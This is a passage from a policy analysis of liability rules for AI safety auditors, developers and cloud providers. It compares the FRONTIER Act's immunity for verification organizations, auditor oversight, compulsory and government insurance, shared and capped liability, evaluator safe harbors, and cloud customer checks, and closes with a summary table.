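The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would protect some auditors rather than the developers they audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, after working on an earlier draft with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates two kinds of audit:

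- A *large* developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework.
- A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a bad report from the government. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree widely about whether safeguards meet that standard, so a court would struggle to find an IVO's conclusion false.

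A licensed IVO would be immune from every federal and state claim for losses that result from a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a law that protects companies supplying vaccines and treatments in a public health emergency. Patients would have to show that the IVO:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
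- knew that it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Plaintiffs suing an independent verification organization (IVO) would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand its files before it had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had followed the act and the regulations couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

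If E were D's licensed IVO and recklessly approved the safeguards, a hospital whose equipment was destroyed in a catastrophic attack would recover nothing from E, and neither, probably, would investors whose shares fell because of the attack. A clinic could still sue E over a small, non-catastrophic failure. The yearly compliance auditors get no immunity, although their job is narrower and easier.

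The immunity would cost the victims in the example at most $10 million, because E has no more than that. More worryingly, E would have less reason to be careful. The bill forbids an IVO from lying in a report, but its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. E's main risk would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke it if a model E had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless E had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives E a good reason to look for flaws, but also to recommend every precaution it can think of, much as rating agencies protected themselves with lower ratings.

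The best argument for the immunity is that a small evaluator can't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster and might never apply for a licence without protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects the bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes. (Ball has worked at the foundation.) But Congress could meet the same concern by capping an IVO's liability instead of abolishing nearly all of it. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June draft already included a liability shield for IVOs. The sponsors' guide to the bill, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions the ban on false reports but not the immunity.

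A cloud provider would get no immunity and might acquire a new duty to stop running a suspended model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and an independent verification organization that discovered such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. A suspension order would also bind anyone who knew about the order and acted together with the developer. That would probably include a cloud provider that kept running the model, which could then owe up to $10 million a day. Wilful violations could lead to prison.

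The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to publish safety information, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Ordinary tort and consumer law would still apply to D and C. California's AB 1405 might also remain in force, because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No vote appears to have taken place by early December.

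Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed blocking the release of models that fail outside tests, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. That would make it much easier to prove that a careless test caused an injury, because failing the test would have kept the model off the market.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The government would have the final say on the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

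An inspector could check E's files before anyone got hurt. The body's standards would also help in court. If they required four weeks of testing and E stopped after two, patients could easily show that E had been careless. If E had done all four, it would have a good defence. C could use accreditation too, by listing only agents that an accredited evaluator had tested.

Business groups doubt that a small body would have enough expertise. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write California's AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But such a body could hire specialists, and much of its work would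 be simpler than writing standards. For example, inspectors could find out that an auditor never ran a test it reported without knowing what the best possible test would be.

The Chamber and three other trade groups had also complained, in a letter about AB 1405, that AI auditors lacked oversight. They wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations". An oversight body could impose those consequences, but it wouldn't compensate victims. The PCAOB's fines, for instance, fund scholarships for accounting students.

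### Insurance instead of auditors the developer chooses

To address the conflict of interest, AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a serious flaw may have to pay for the damage, so it has its own reason to find out how dangerous the agent is. It could hire E to test the agent, and E would then be working for a company that wants to know about any flaws.

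If D had to carry $1 billion of insurance, and the policy paid in full, the victims in the example wouldn't need to claim against E or C to be compensated. The insurer might then try to recover some of the money from E or C, so compulsory insurance wouldn't necessarily end third-party liability.

Insurers may not be ready, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, because they can't see which models a client runs, how it uses them, or whether the safety measures it describes exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security. An Institute for Law & AI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurance startup, also raises the question of whether insurers will reduce harm or just use legal tactics to protect their clients from having to pay.

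A legal requirement to carry insurance would help with access, because D couldn't operate without a policy and would have to let the insurer inspect it. It wouldn't supply the missing expertise, and the insurer would need good tests as much as E does. Premiums that don't reflect how careful a developer is can also weaken its incentive to be careful. Few insurers would risk $1 billion on one developer, since current AI policies typically stop at tens of millions.

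Trout (2024) proposes that the government run the insurance for AI disasters. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Independent experts would help model the risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on *effective compute*, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. Effective compute is easier to measure than safety, but two developers using the same amount would pay the same fee even if one neglected its safeguards.

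Trout also argues that developers should be strictly and *exclusively* liable for such disasters. D would owe damages even if it had been careful, and E and C would owe nothing. International nuclear treaties similarly make the operator of a power plant solely liable for an accident. Victims would know whom to sue, and the insurance would protect them if D went bankrupt. But C would then have no financial reason to press D for better safeguards, and Bellon's study of factories suggests that such pressure can work.

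### Making rival developers share the loss

Another proposal would make the leading AI companies pay part of the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe. Suppose D went bankrupt and could pay only $300 million of the $1 billion, and seven rivals had to cover half of the rest. Each rival would owe $50 million, and victims would collect $650 million in total.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give the companies a reason to monitor each other and share safety technology. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients. Rivals understand frontier models better than any ordinary insurer does, so they may judge each other's risks well.

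Careful companies would pay for careless ones, though a mutual insurer could reduce the unfairness by charging risky members more or refusing to cover them. Members could abuse that power to keep out a new competitor, so competition regulators would have to watch them closely. Cloud companies that train frontier models would have to contribute as D's competitors, even if they had never sold D computing power.

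### Strict liability with a cap

After Enron, two American law professors, Frank Partnoy and John Coffee, debated how to make auditors and underwriters liable without bankrupting them. Their proposals, which were not about AI, would both have removed the defence of reasonable investigation. An auditor or underwriter would have had to pay, up to a limit, when its client's statements proved fraudulent.

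Partnoy and Coffee disagreed about how to limit gatekeepers' liability. Partnoy wanted gatekeepers to pay a percentage of the client's damages, which the parties would agree in advance, subject to a legal minimum. Coffee preferred a cap based on a multiple of the fees the client had paid. Suppose the law extended both ideas to AI safety claims, and an evaluator charged $500,000 to a developer that later owed $1 billion in damages. With a cap of ten times the fee, the evaluator would owe at most $5 million, which it could afford. If it had agreed to pay 5 per cent of the damages, it would owe $50 million and go bankrupt.

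Partnoy's percentage has the advantage of rising with the harm, whereas a fee-based cap would be the same whether D's agent disrupted one hospital or a thousand. A fee-based cap could also be too low to motivate better testing. If two more weeks of work cut the chance that E endorsed a false claim from 10 to 5 per cent, a $5 million cap would make that work worth only $250,000 to E, far less than the cost of a moderate (AAL-2) audit.

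Strict liability suits AI auditing in one respect, because nobody would have to decide how much testing was enough. Patients would have to prove only that E endorsed the claim, that it was false, and that it led to their injuries. But a careful E would pay as much as a careless one. E would raise its fees, and honest developers might stop hiring it, as Hamdani warned.

A less radical reform would cap liability only for carelessness. Germany, for example, caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary carelessness at €16 million per audit. E could still defend itself by showing that it had tested properly, but the burden of proof would be on the patients.

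### Protecting honest evaluators

Safe harbor proposals fall into two kinds. One kind would protect evaluators from developers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Anthropic's proposed rules for independent evaluators would generally let them publish criticism of a developer if they kept its confidential information secret. The company also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on one developer. These protections take nothing away from injured patients, and there is little reason to oppose them if researchers disclose dangerous flaws responsibly.

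Other proposals would also protect evaluators from lawsuits by people who were harmed. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They add that the protection should avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to pay. This is difficult if D is bankrupt, because protecting E may then leave patients with only C to sue, or nobody.

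The law could combine strict liability for endorsements with protection for honest research by treating them as separate activities. An evaluator that published its own findings and clearly stated what it tested would be liable for that report only if it lied or was reckless. If it sold a developer the right to advertise that the evaluator "confirmed the safeguards", it would be strictly liable up to a cap, or without a cap if it knew the claim was false.

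A better test than payment alone for separating the two would be whether E agreed to let D use its name to reassure customers or investors. D might pay E for a frank private report that no customer will see, and an unpaid evaluator might let a developer use its name in an advertisement. Coffee's cap of ten times the fee would need a minimum amount for unpaid endorsements, because it would otherwise be zero.

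An evaluator could get around a rule based on consent by refusing consent, as the rating agencies did with prospectuses, while D hinted that outsiders had approved the agent. To prevent this, the law could require D to say plainly whether the evaluator stands behind D's claim. A complete ban on mentioning published research would be simpler but might violate constitutional free speech protections.

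Under the combined rule, E would owe nothing if it had accurately reported its two-week test of the older version and never approved D's sentence. If E had replied "looks fine" to D's draft sales page, it would owe damages up to the cap. METR could keep publishing reviews of documents like Anthropic's risk report without taking on strict liability. Nobody appears to have drafted such a rule for AI. The cap would also leave most of a $1 billion loss unpaid.

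### Checking cloud customers

Proposals for cloud companies borrow from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies should help governments regulate advanced AI by protecting models from theft, keeping records of large AI projects, checking certain facts about what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

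Cloud companies already have much of the information this requires because they use it to bill customers. If D rents 50,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, it will pass 10^26 operations in about 58 days. C can therefore work out from D's bill that D is probably training a frontier model, but not whether D's safeguards work.

California's SB 1047 would have turned some of these ideas into law. Before a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator of a computing cluster would have had to:

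- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it planned to do;
- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly the machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill would have required C to be able to switch off D's agent, but not to check D's claim about E. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, criticising its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

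The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower federal rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Even a final rule wouldn't affect an American developer like D.

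### Privacy limits on monitoring

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally forbids cloud companies that offer storage or computing to the public from voluntarily giving the government customers' stored communications or account records. The law has exceptions for emergencies, customer consent, and court orders and other legal demands. Congress could add another exception for AI reports, but a state probably couldn't override the federal law.

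The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, could also limit reforms. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A law giving officials instant access to C's customer records could fail for the same reason. But in 1974 the Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large domestic cash transactions, so a carefully written duty to report large training runs might well survive.

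The risk to privacy depends on what C has to report. How many chips D used, and for how long, may be commercially sensitive, but it reveals nothing about D's users. Inspecting the agent's conversations could expose hospital patients' medical details. C could get D's permission for most of the checks it needs through their contract, but D can't consent on behalf of its users.

### Knowing a customer and checking its claims

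Customer checks would make no difference in the example, because C already knows who D is, where its money comes from and what it sells. The checks are meant to catch criminals, hostile governments and companies that hide large training runs, not a well-known developer that exaggerates what an evaluator found.

They could still affect C's liability indirectly. If C had to record serious incidents involving D's agent, hospitals could use those records to prove that C knew about the danger. C might therefore record as little as the law allowed. A law could discourage this by protecting a cloud company that promptly reported a problem and suspended new sales, while leaving it liable if it ignored what it had found.

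A duty to verify safety claims would have to be separate. The simplest version would apply only when C itself sells an agent. Before listing it, C would have to obtain an independent report on the version for sale and check that D's description matched the report. That check might take a day and would have exposed D's lie, because E had tested an earlier version. C wouldn't have to judge whether E's tests were good enough, which is a job for an oversight body.

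Lawmakers could make it harder for C to use the duty against competitors by requiring it to apply the same rule to its own models and give written reasons when it rejects somebody else's. Suspending an agent that hospitals already use is much riskier than refusing to list it, so C should normally warn the hospitals first and give them time to disconnect it safely.

The table compares the proposals if each became law without the others.

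| Proposal | Who bears the loss | Does it work if the developer is insolvent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield for certified developers, as in the early SB 813 | Injured people, unless the misconduct was intentional | No; it also protects others who could pay | Certified companies have less reason to be careful |
| FRONTIER Act immunity for IVOs | D and C under ordinary law; victims bear the rest | No | Even a reckless IVO is usually safe after a catastrophe |
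| Oversight body for auditors | The same people as now | No | It may prevent harm but doesn't compensate anyone |
| Compulsory private insurance | D's insurer, up to the policy limit | Yes, up to the limit | Insurers can't yet judge the risk well |
| Government disaster insurance | A scheme funded by developers' fees | Yes | Fees based on computing power don't reward safety |
| Shared liability among developers | D's rivals, for part of the loss | Yes, in part | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
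| Strict but capped liability for assurers | E, up to the cap | Only slightly | The cap is tiny beside a catastrophic loss |
| Protection for good-faith evaluators | D, or the victims if D can't pay | No | Honest research is hard to separate from endorsement |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | The same people as now | No | They don't test safety claims |
| Duty on cloud sellers to verify claims | C, if it neglects the duty | Yes, if C is liable for the whole loss | C could use it against competitors |
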